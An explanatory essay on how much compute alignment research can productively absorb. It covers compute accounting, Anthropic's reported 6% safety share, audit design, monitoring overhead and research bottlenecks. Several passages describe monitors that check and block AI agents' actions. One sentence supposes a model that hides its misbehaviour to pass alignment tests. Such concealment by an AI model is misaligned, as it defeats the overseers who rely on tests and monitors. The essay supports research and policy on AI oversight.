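# How much compute alignment research can productively absorb

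## What compute for alignment research means

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably act as intended and how to check that they do. Much of it consists of experiments on AI models, run on the same specialised chips that AI companies use to build and sell their products. Compute, the computing work these chips do, is scarce. The economist Li Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has stated that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply. So when alignment researchers get an hour on a chip, somebody else at the company usually wanted it too.

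Compute for alignment research can be expressed as a share of a lab's compute. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, to devote a minimum share to safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. Whether 25% is a lot depends on what counts toward it and on how much researchers could do with the chips.

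### What a lab uses its chips for

The first and usually longest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text or other data. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Some alignment work therefore happens during ordinary product training, and its compute is part of the training budget.

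Before the training run that produces a released model, labs run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this earlier work made up most of the R&D compute spending at each of the three companies they studied. Most empirical alignment research also needs experiment compute, meaning compute used to train and test models in order to learn something.

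Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. A lab runs models for its customers, but also to test them, to write its own code, and to generate the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning, so training and inference overlap. When an AI system works as a researcher, its thinking also uses inference compute, in addition to whatever compute its experiments use.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of how all this might add up at one lab:

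| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that also feeds back into training | 2% |
| Other research, including safety research | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle (spares, downtime, new racks not yet in use) | 7% |

Other schemes are coarser. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sorts compute into AI research, safety research and serving customers, and Gan's model uses much the same three categories. These schemes are easier to work with, but they have no separate category for misuse classifiers or idle chips, so whoever fills in the form has to count those under one of the three.

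### Counting compute

The most basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers use it to describe the size of a training run. Labs and cloud providers more often count GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Denain and Wu connect the two, and both to money, with a formula that amounts to this:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

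Cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job reaches. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about 940,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $1.9 million at $2 an hour. At 15%, the same run needs twice the GPU-hours and costs twice as much, but produces the same results.

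Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a lab's safety research is mostly small experiments, it will probably account for a larger share of the lab's GPU-hours than of its FLOP.

Labs also own or rent several kinds of chip, and an hour on one of Nvidia's newest chips does far more work than an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work, and would have companies publish the conversion ratios. The ratios involve some judgement. Nvidia's H800 counts as one H100 by peak speed, but it is worth somewhat less for a large training run because it moves data more slowly, both within its memory and between chips.

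### Which work counts as alignment research

Published figures mostly concern safety research, which includes alignment research and other work on preventing harm. Anthropic's *Research* page, for example, lists an alignment team alongside an interpretability team that studies how models work internally, a red team that stress-tests models to find out what they can do, and a team that studies effects on society. Some interpretability work is alignment research by the definition above, since it offers a way to check whether a model acts as intended. A study of how well a model can find software flaws is safety research but not alignment research. The share devoted to safety research is therefore an upper limit on the share devoted to alignment, and it may be much higher than the actual alignment share.

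*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (theory and judgement about what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work, which makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by improving its training data. Experiment compute goes to empirical research. Conceptual research needs hardly any compute while humans do it, but would need inference compute if AI systems took it over. Direct work uses training compute in an amount that scales with the model a lab is about to release, and it does not necessarily produce general knowledge.

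Capability research is research that makes AI systems more capable, whatever its other effects, so one project can be both alignment and capability research. For example, a method that gets models to follow instructions more faithfully makes them both safer and better products. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate the two, partly because the company knows much more about the work than the regulator does.

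Dean and Larsen use a strict rule that counts compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than label capability research as safety. Both pairs want to slow capability progress, and the strict rule makes sense for that purpose. It is less suited to measuring how much alignment research a lab does, because it leaves out every alignment project with a commercial side benefit. A lab could honestly report quite different safety shares for the same work under a strict rule and a generous one.

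Day-to-day safeguards are a different matter. Labs run classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse, and monitors that watch what AI agents do on the labs' own systems. At Anthropic, one monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

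All of this protects people, but it takes compute for as long as it runs. The amount grows with usage, and the protection ends when the lab switches the monitor off. A research finding takes compute once and can then improve every later model. Designing a better monitor is therefore research, while running it is operations, although the monitor's logs can become data for a study. In Dean and Larsen's example, misuse classifiers take 4% of compute and non-capability research takes another 4%, so a lab that added them together could double its reported safety share without running any more experiments.

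### Three tests of productive absorption

To say that alignment research can absorb some amount of compute might mean any of three things, each stricter than the last.

The weakest test of whether researchers can absorb compute is whether they can spend it at all. Almost any budget passes eventually, because researchers can always repeat an experiment with a thousand different random starting points. A budget can still fail in the short run if chips arrive before anyone has jobs ready for them.

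A stricter test is whether the compute adds knowledge, meaning that somebody can conclude something from the results that they could not have concluded before. The same test applies to capability research. OpenAI had more chips than before when it trained GPT-5. Epoch AI, the research institute that also published Denain and Wu's estimates, argued that OpenAI still used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5, partly because it had not yet worked out how to scale up the later stage of training productively.

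The strictest test is whether compute adds more in alignment research than it would in its next best use. This is the test that matters for setting alignment research's share of compute. It depends on the marginal return, which is what one more unit of compute adds, rather than the average return over all units. Suppose a team works on equally important questions, and a thousand GPU-hours in the next best use is worth as much as settling three of them. Suppose also that the team settles the following numbers of questions per week at four levels of compute.

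| GPU-hours per week | Questions settled | Average per thousand | Added by the last thousand | The last thousand passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | all three tests |
| 2,000 | 14 | 7 | 4 | all three tests |
| 3,000 | 15 | 5 | 1 | the first two |
| 4,000 | 15 | 3.75 | 0 | only the first |

The right budget here is 2,000 GPU-hours. Someone who looked only at the average would approve 4,000, because the average of 3.75 is still above three, but the last 2,000 hours would do more good elsewhere. This mistake is easy to make because a team's record shows its average but gives little evidence of what the next thousand hours would have added.

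In real cases the figure of three is the hard part, because questions about alignment, revenue from customers and progress in capabilities have no natural common unit. Gan measures everything in the services that customers lose, and asks which source of safety compute removes the most risk per unit of lost service. A lab that puts more weight on revenue, or a government that puts more weight on catastrophe, could accept every number in the table's second column and still want a different budget. The next best use of the compute may also be another kind of safety work. AI Futures Project notes that safety work can use compute ahead of time, to do the science, or at runtime, to improve monitoring, and that the two compete for chips.

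The comparison also assumes that chips can move from one use to another, and mostly they can. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its stock-market filing, which Gan quotes. But it also warns there that if its needs change, it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them. If chips can't do the alternative job, using them elsewhere takes nothing away from it.

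### Shares and amounts

A fixed share of a lab's compute grows as the lab's fleet grows. Suppose a lab has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and gives 5% of them, or 5,000, to safety research. If the fleet doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, then after a year the lab has 400,000 and the same 5% is 20,000. If the lab had promised 5,000 chips instead, it could keep that promise with only 1.25% of the fleet. Doubling every six months is on the fast side. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times a year, which would turn the 5,000 into 13,000.

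OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Although stated as a percentage, the pledge was a fixed amount, because it excluded any chips the company bought afterwards.

Four times the compute does not necessarily allow four times the experiments, though. If the newest models take four times as much compute to train and run, researchers who want to study them can run only as many experiments as before. Gan's model goes further by making the growth of safety knowledge depend only on the share of compute. That seems too pessimistic for work that can be done on small models, but about right for work that needs the largest ones.

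The percentage also depends on which compute is counted in the total. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capability research takes 4% of all compute but 6% of research compute, which excludes serving customers, safeguards and idle chips. Anthropic's figure of about 6% for a week in July 2026, reported by EconoTimes in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), is a share of research compute. A share of compute also doesn't measure effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share is compatible with a large staff working hard.

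### Four things that could be in short supply

The table of questions settled varied only compute. With more researchers or better ideas, the third thousand GPU-hours might have settled five questions instead of one. How much compute the research can absorb therefore depends on its binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output most because the other inputs can't be fully used without more of it. There are four main candidates.

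- **Compute** is the constraint when researchers have worthwhile experiments ready and no chips to run them on.
- **Ideas** are the constraint when chips stand free and nobody can name an experiment that would teach them much.
- **People** are the constraint when good experiments are waiting for someone with the skill to set them up and interpret the results.
- **Serial time** is the constraint when each step has to wait for the result of the one before, so that extra chips and extra staff would hardly bring the answer forward.

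## Measuring how much is spent now

Anyone who wants to set a safety share needs to know the current share. To produce a number like Anthropic's 6% of AI research and development (R&D) compute, a lab must first make several choices about method, and some of them can change the result by as much as its own size.

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log everything its chips do, sort the log and add it up, publish the totals, and let an independent auditor check them. They call the result a verified compute allocation disclosure, an idea Lifland had argued for a week earlier. All three mainly want outsiders to be able to confirm that a company has slowed its capability research, but the same records would also yield a safety share. Dean and Larsen published their proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

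### From chip logs to a percentage

Before logging starts, someone has to choose whether to measure safety research as a share of all compute or of research compute. Suppose a lab uses 4 units of compute for safety research, 64 for capability research and 32 for everything else. If it then adds 30 units to serve new customers, safety's share of all compute falls from 4% to 3.1%, although safety research still uses 4 units. Its share of research compute stays at 5.9%. Research compute is therefore the better base for judging how a lab divides its research effort. It is a worse base for a rule that a lab has reason to evade, because the lab can raise its safety share by relabelling some capability research as product work.

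The log needs enough detail for a stranger to work out later what each job was for. For a research job, Dean and Larsen would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data sets. They would also record which AI agent started the job, if one did, and which further jobs and agents the job started. For a model serving customers, the log would hold the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether that text later feeds into training. It would also hold the text itself, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep it. The links between entries matter because agents now launch experiments. An agent may spend a few GPU-hours reading and planning, then start a training run a thousand times larger, and an auditor must be able to trace one entry to the other.

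The next step is to convert between chip types, which can greatly change the safety share if safety researchers get the older hardware. If they have 1,000 H100s, for example, while capability researchers have 9,000 newer chips that each do the work of 2.5 H100s, safety research has 10% of the research compute in raw GPU-hours but 4.3% in H100-equivalents (1,000 out of 23,500).

Idle chips should be counted separately. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, which describes how the research institute runs its own chips, distinguishes availability (how often the hardware is ready for work) from occupancy (how much of that ready time has a job in it). A thousand chips offer 168,000 GPU-hours a week. With 95% availability and 90% occupancy, jobs fill about 144,000 of those hours, and the other 14.5% are idle. Reserved chips can also sit idle. If a lab promises to reserve 5% of its fleet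 for safety research and jobs fill only 60% of the reserved hours, the lab has kept its promise, but safety research has used only 3% of the fleet's hours.

This process leaves the company with a split like Dean and Larsen's invented one, with 64% of all compute going to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to misuse classifiers.

### Sorting safety research from capability research

Sorting requires the most judgment, and Dean and Larsen would give it to a mix of AI classifiers and people. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of "capabilities activities": restricting those activities should slow AI progress substantially, this should remain true when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the definition, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

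Westover and Sheffield point out that a definition counting everything a lab does as capabilities work would meet all three principles. They prefer a narrower definition, partly so that labs under a cap can spend the rest of their compute on safety. Doubtful cases count as capabilities, and work that takes little compute can go in any category, since it hardly affects the total. Three borderline cases show how these principles might apply, though another careful reader could disagree on some details.

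A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A lab may build one to reward honesty, which is an alignment goal. But nearly the same methods make a model better at writing code, and a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to describe all its reward models as honesty models. So reward modelling for a product planned for release should count as capability research. A study of how small research models exploit flaws in their reward models could still count as safety research.

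**Interpretability that improves training.** Research into what goes on inside a model is safety research as long as that is all it does. But an interpretability team might work out which training documents make a model worse at reasoning, and the pretraining team might then remove them. Dean and Larsen list data filtering among their central examples of capability compute, so the filtering and the training runs that test it belong in that category. The original study is harder to classify, because nobody knew when it ran that it would be useful in this way. A workable rule would leave the old log entries unchanged and reclassify the line of work from the day its results enter a training pipeline.

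**Evaluations.** Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities counts as safety research because it doesn't make the model more capable. But running the same test on twenty half-trained versions to choose the best training recipe is part of capability research. Dean and Larsen's illustration includes an invented log entry for a research job of 12,400 GPU-hours that runs a file called evals.py on a data set called rl-envs-v2. The file name suggests a test, while the data set's name suggests practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A classifier would have to check which job started this one and how the results were used. If that didn't settle it, the job would count as capabilities.

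If these three kinds of work used 5% of a lab's research compute, a safety share of 6% under a strict classification would be 11% under a generous one.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published its estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. *Measurements* covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is performed by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process."

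The compute figures are for 13 to 20 July 2026. IT之家 also reports that safety research received about 12% of the compute in the part of R&D that AI systems carry out, compared with 6% for AI R&D as a whole.

The 12% is easy to misread. It does not mean that AI carried out 12% of the research. It means that of the compute that went into AI-led research, about an eighth was for safety. Together the two figures also limit how large the AI-led part can have been. If AI-led research took a fraction *a* of R&D compute, and safety had a share *s* of the remainder, then

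0.06 = 0.12 × *a* + *s* × (1 − *a*)

Since *s* can't be negative, *a* can't be more than about one half. If *a* was a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research was 4%. Large training runs may explain the gap. They take a great deal of compute, and if most of them fall outside the AI-led category, they lower the 6% without affecting the 12%. So these figures don't show that Anthropic's AI systems favor safety research twice as much as its staff do.

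Anthropic calls its 6% estimate conservative, and IT之家 gives two reasons. The company did not count work that improves both capabilities and safety, which is the strict rule for borderline cases. It also left out the compute for its safety classifiers. Including either would raise the estimate, so the 6% is not comparable with a figure from another lab that does include them.

A single week is also a short sample. A lab might have 100 units of research compute, with safety research steadily using 6 and one large pretraining run using 40. If the run's chips sit idle the week after it ends, and the lab doesn't count idle chips in the total, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% (6 out of 60) even though the lab's priorities haven't changed. Readers can't tell whether the July figure comes from a typical week, and an average over a quarter would be much more informative. According to IT之家, Anthropic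 describes the measurements as prototypes and says that comparing labs would require common methods and independent verification. Anthropic also expects the numbers to shift if the labs coordinate on slowing down.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third to serving customers. The July week falls in the third quarter, when the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If R&D still took more than half, and if 6% was typical of the quarter, safety research used roughly $300 million to $600 million worth of compute in those three months, or 3% to 6% of the total.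 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute for all purposes in 2023, so even a small share of its current spending can be a very large budget by the standards of a few years ago. These figures don't show whether researchers can use that much compute well.

### Publishing and auditing the numbers

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their allocation every two weeks, along with the method, the ratios they used to convert between chips, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. They also suggest that each company describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute each uses.

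This sampling can catch mislabelled work with little effort, at least when the project is large. If the draws are independent, a project that takes 10% of the non-capability compute has a 96% chance of appearing among the 30. One that takes 1% has only a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, but if it runs for a year, it is almost certain to appear in at least one of the 26 reports. A company could still split a big project into many small ones with innocent descriptions, and a reader would then have to notice the pattern.

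Someone also has to be accountable for the numbers. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move it somewhere with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect this to make companies do a lot of internal checking, since a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure will want to be sure it is correct.

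As Lifland describes it, the auditor must check that the compute it can see goes where the company says, and that the company has no other compute out of sight. The company's own log isn't enough for the second check, because a hidden cluster would not be in it. Contracts with chip and cloud suppliers would help, but the public can't yet use Anthropic's for this purpose. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call Anthropic's filing the first largely audited look at the company's finances, but object that it has not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

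Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would be unreliable if companies had strong reasons to cheat, for instance by using outside chips or misclassifying work. They estimate that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. That may be accurate enough to tell whether a company has cut its capability research from 64% of its compute to 20%, but it is much less helpful for measuring the safety share. The invented lab spends only 4% of its compute on all its non-capability research. An error of 6% of all compute would be larger than that, and an error of 6% of the capability figure would be nearly as large, at 3.8% of all compute. A regulator who set a minimum safety share of 5% could not rely on such an audit to tell a lab that complied from one that did almost no safety research. The random sample of projects would be a better check because it measures the safety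 share directly.

Auditors may also be limited in what they can tell the public. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how this might go. METR, an evaluation group, had extensive access to the company to judge how far AI was speeding up its research. It could publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had redacted. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

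An audit of compute could still be partly useful after similar redactions. The percentages reveal little, and a reader could take the auditor's word for them. Redacting the project descriptions would be a bigger problem, because outsiders need them to judge how the projects were sorted, but they are also what a company would most want to keep from its competitors.

### Adding the cost of monitoring

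In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this. The figure is not a share of OpenAI's total compute, and it is unrelated to the 20% of compute that the company pledged to alignment in 2023. Monitoring at that rate would add 2% to a lab's total compute if the monitored work made up a tenth of that total, and 10% if it made up half. Converting OpenAI's figure into a share of its compute therefore requires knowing how much work the system covers, and the result would still be a share for monitoring, not research.

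Still, a lab might well want to include monitoring in its safety share, and doing so changes the share a lot. The table below uses Dean and Larsen's invented lab and counts all of its non-capability research as safety research. In the last two rows, the lab also monitors half of its capability research with 20% extra compute, which adds 6.4 units to the original 100.

| What the lab counts as safety | Base | Safety share |
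|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4.0% |
| Research only | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Research and misuse classifiers | Research compute plus classifiers | 11.1% |
| Research, classifiers and monitoring | All compute | 13.5% |
| Research, classifiers and monitoring | Research compute plus classifiers and monitoring | 18.4% |

The lab does the same safety research in every row. Anthropic's 6% corresponds to the second row, though Anthropic may classify borderline work differently. A figure for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other company is comparable only if it also corresponds to that row. The simplest protection for a regulator is to ask for research and monitoring as separate shares of all compute. Otherwise a lab could meet a required minimum by expanding its monitoring, which may be worth doing, without giving its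 researchers any more chips.

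## Finding what holds the research back

A lab that doubles the share of its research compute used for safety, from 6% to 12%, might learn a great deal more or might mostly rerun old experiments. The outcome depends on what limits the research most. The lab can often find this out from records it already keeps, such as its job scheduler's logs, its list of proposed projects and its hiring plans.

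### Signs of each limit

| Sign | Likely constraint | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requests wait in a queue, or managers refuse them | Compute | Teams ask for more than they need because they expect cuts |
| A team leaves its allotted chips unused | Ideas or people | The chips are the wrong kind, or the team is saving its hours for a large run |
| Good proposals have nobody to carry them out | People | Good candidates exist, but the lab has capped hiring |
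| Researchers have no proposals they believe in | Ideas | They stopped proposing expensive experiments after earlier refusals |
| Finished results wait for someone to read them | People | The experiments weren't worth running |

Each sign has more than one possible cause, so it helps to look at several together. A long queue suggests a shortage of chips if the cluster is full, but poor scheduling if the cluster is only 60% full, because a job that needs 512 chips at once can wait for days while a thousand chips sit idle in small groups. Repeated refusals of requests for compute are stronger evidence than a queue, especially if the lab had promised the compute. OpenAI reportedly turned down requests from the team to which it had promised 20%. Unread results are a reason to be wary of granting more compute, since more experiments would add to the backlog.

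A lack of good proposals is the hardest sign to interpret, because researchers fit their plans to their budgets. A team that has had eight chips for three years has probably become good at questions it can answer with eight chips, and has hired people who like such questions. If someone offers it 800 chips, it may have nothing ready to run. The team can't use the chips this month, but it might be able to after a year of planning.

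### Compute, people or ideas

People who work on AI safety disagree about which input is scarcest. The case for compute is strongest for researchers outside the large companies. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, argues that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, and that the cost of running them keeps many non-industry researchers out. Researchers inside the companies also lack the compute for some experiments. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that finding every feature (roughly, every concept a model represents) in one of the company's own models would take much more compute than training that model had. Some alignment experiments could therefore use enormous amounts of compute, but they may not be the best use of it.

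The opposite view is that people or ideas must be the constraint, because most current safety work is cheap. Few if any published safety experiments use nearly as much compute as training a frontier model, and theoretical work needs almost none. Anthropic's caution about its 6% figure also supports this view. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers with small budgets would do cheap work whether or not expensive work was more useful.

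Even if people are the constraint, there are plenty of applicants. More than 20 fellowship programmes now train AI safety researchers, and they expect 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Employers find it hard to judge research taste, a sense of which questions are worth asking, from an application, so they use fellowships partly as long trial periods to assess it. Managers and operations staff may be harder to find than researchers, since only about seven fellowships train people for non-research roles, with around 300 fellows this year. Some large organisations have also had the capacity to grow but couldn't get internal approval for new positions, and more chips wouldn't solve that either.

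These figures count people entering the field, not people working in it, and some fellows will leave or do a second fellowship. Even so, the constraint could change quickly. If a quarter of the 2026 fellows stayed on as researchers, the field would gain 500 to 625 people. If each used eight H100s full-time, together they would need 4,000 to 5,000, about as many as a lab with 100,000 H100s would set aside under a 5% safety share.

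A more pessimistic position is that the field doesn't yet have a sound conception of the problem, so no input would help much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have compared the field to alchemy, are probably its best-known advocates. The essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a milder version in one of its two scenarios, where AI is speeding up capability research tenfold by 2030, but alignment research doesn't get a large speedup until 2032 because it depends on new concepts and has fewer clear signals of success. In the other scenario, AI solves key problems in alignment theory while capability research waits for more compute.

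The pessimistic position is difficult to test because its supporters expect more compute to produce more papers but little help with systems more capable than their overseers, and papers are much easier to count than such help is to measure. Even if the pessimists are right, experiments can still show that a concept is confused, for example when two tests that should both measure honesty give opposite results for the same model. These experiments are often small, and on the pessimistic view they should get compute before attempts to scale up existing methods.

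### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on bottlenecks inside a lab comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which covered AI research in general rather than alignment research specifically. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing staffing data, employee surveys and figures on training compute, and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

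The interviews suggest that writing code is no longer a constraint. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR an idea used to take a day or two to code, so people left some experiments untried. With AI assistance, they try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

Faster coding raises the demand for compute. Suppose an experiment uses 500 GPU-hours and takes two days to set up. One researcher can start 2.5 experiments in a five-day week, which use 1,250 GPU-hours. If faster coding cuts the setup time to half a day, the same researcher can start ten experiments a week and use 5,000 GPU-hours. A compute budget that was ample could become the main constraint within months, even if it stays the same size.

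At least one of Anthropic's researchers seems to have noticed this, describing themselves as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." The quotation is third-hand, from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a blog post about METR's report. METR, however, found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and according to Barlark it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute.

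Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the post that Barlark summarises, offers a way to reconcile these statements: compute may limit what a researcher can do today, while the company can get around the limit by giving research more chips. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes labour ten times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). The next GPU-hour also adds about 3.5 times as much progress as before, so the company has a strong reason to move more compute into research. METR credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below half, because some of the acceleration came from research compute that the company added as its researchers became more productive.

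This argument depends on how easily the company can find more compute. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra GPU-hour costs the same as the last, which is unlikely when the chips must come from training or customers. In Barlark's summary, AI would deserve the full 80% only if that cost rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the overall speedup to the labour needed to produce it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, estimates that researchers' work must have sped up about tenfold for AI alone to double the pace of progress. The overall speedup is smaller because testing ideas takes experiment compute as well as labour, and because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If Cotra and Tadepalli are even roughly right, labour is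 no longer the scarcest input in Anthropic's AI research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can see METR's conclusion about them but not its reasons. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it.

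Some of this probably applies to alignment research. Alignment experiments involve much the same programming as other AI experiments, so as coding gets easier, they too should be limited more by compute and ideas.

The finding about experiment compute applies less easily to alignment teams. A company that runs short can buy chips or take them from another use, whereas an alignment team can only ask the company for more. So the team may be short of compute even when the company isn't. Tadepalli's model suggests that the team's position could get worse as AI improves, because each GPU-hour becomes more valuable to the capability researchers who compete with the team for chips.

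Alignment research may also benefit less from running more experiments. Trying ten ideas and keeping the best one works only if a test can show which is best, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour might score the same on an alignment test as a model that behaves well. Someone then has to look more closely at both, so running ten times as many experiments could create a backlog of results to interpret.

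### Compute for outside researchers

Programmes that give compute to researchers outside the labs are a natural test of whether compute is scarce. The Center for AI Safety runs a free cluster of 256 A100s, the Nvidia chips that came before the H100. Their combined peak speed is about that of 80 H100s. At some point the Center stopped accepting applications. According to the Center's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, it also reserved the application mainly for professors because capacity was limited.

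So demand seems to have exceeded supply, but that is weak evidence because the compute was free. A researcher with a mildly interesting idea would apply for free chips, but not if they cost $2 an hour. The Center for AI Safety also says the cluster has supported many research projects. That shows that researchers can use the compute, and probably that it adds knowledge. It doesn't show how much of the work would have happened anyway, on rented chips or smaller models.

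The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger programme called the Alignment Project. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute can add cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications. The programme has £27 million in all, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

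These numbers are evidence against the idea that almost nobody has a proposal to make, though the institute rejected most applicants at the first stage, where it judged relevance, feasibility, innovation and team strength, among other things. They are weaker evidence about compute, because applicants were asking for salaries, time and chips together. One grant supports economists studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, which may need hardly any compute. Another supports physicists at Stanford who will test a new training method "at meaningful scale." If the institute published how much compute each applicant requested and how much each grantee used, outsiders could tell which kind of project is more common.

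When the project launched, it offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. At $1.30 to the pound and $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy about 3.3 million GPU-hours, or roughly 370 chips for a year. The credits are worth only 1% or 2% of the $300 million to $600 million of compute that Anthropic's safety research may have used in a single quarter. Outside researchers could be very short of compute while safety teams at a frontier lab have plenty. If so, moving a small part of a lab's share to outsiders might achieve more than raising that share.

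The projects are too young to judge by their results, but the shortlist could eventually provide a good comparison. The 41 shortlisted teams that were not selected were probably similar in quality to the weakest of the 60 that were. If the institute followed both groups for several years, it could estimate what its support had added. Fellowships that give each fellow a compute budget could gather evidence faster and more cheaply by recording how much of the budget fellows leave unspent and how many ask for more.

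### Asking teams and checking their answers

Someone setting a compute budget can't wait several years, but can ask each team what it would do with twice its present compute and with ten times as much. With twice as much, a team would mostly run experiments already in its queue, so a good answer is a list of specific experiments. Ten times as much might allow work the team has never considered because it lacked the compute, such as repeating a study on the lab's largest model.

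For each experiment, the team should say how many GPU-hours it needs, who would run it, who would interpret it, and what the team would conclude from each possible result. These details help identify the constraint. If the same two people are listed for every experiment, the team is short of people. If the additional experiments are all repeats with new random starting points, it is probably short of ideas. Asking what the team would drop if it lost half its compute also helps, because naming something trivial wouldn't make the team's need look greater.

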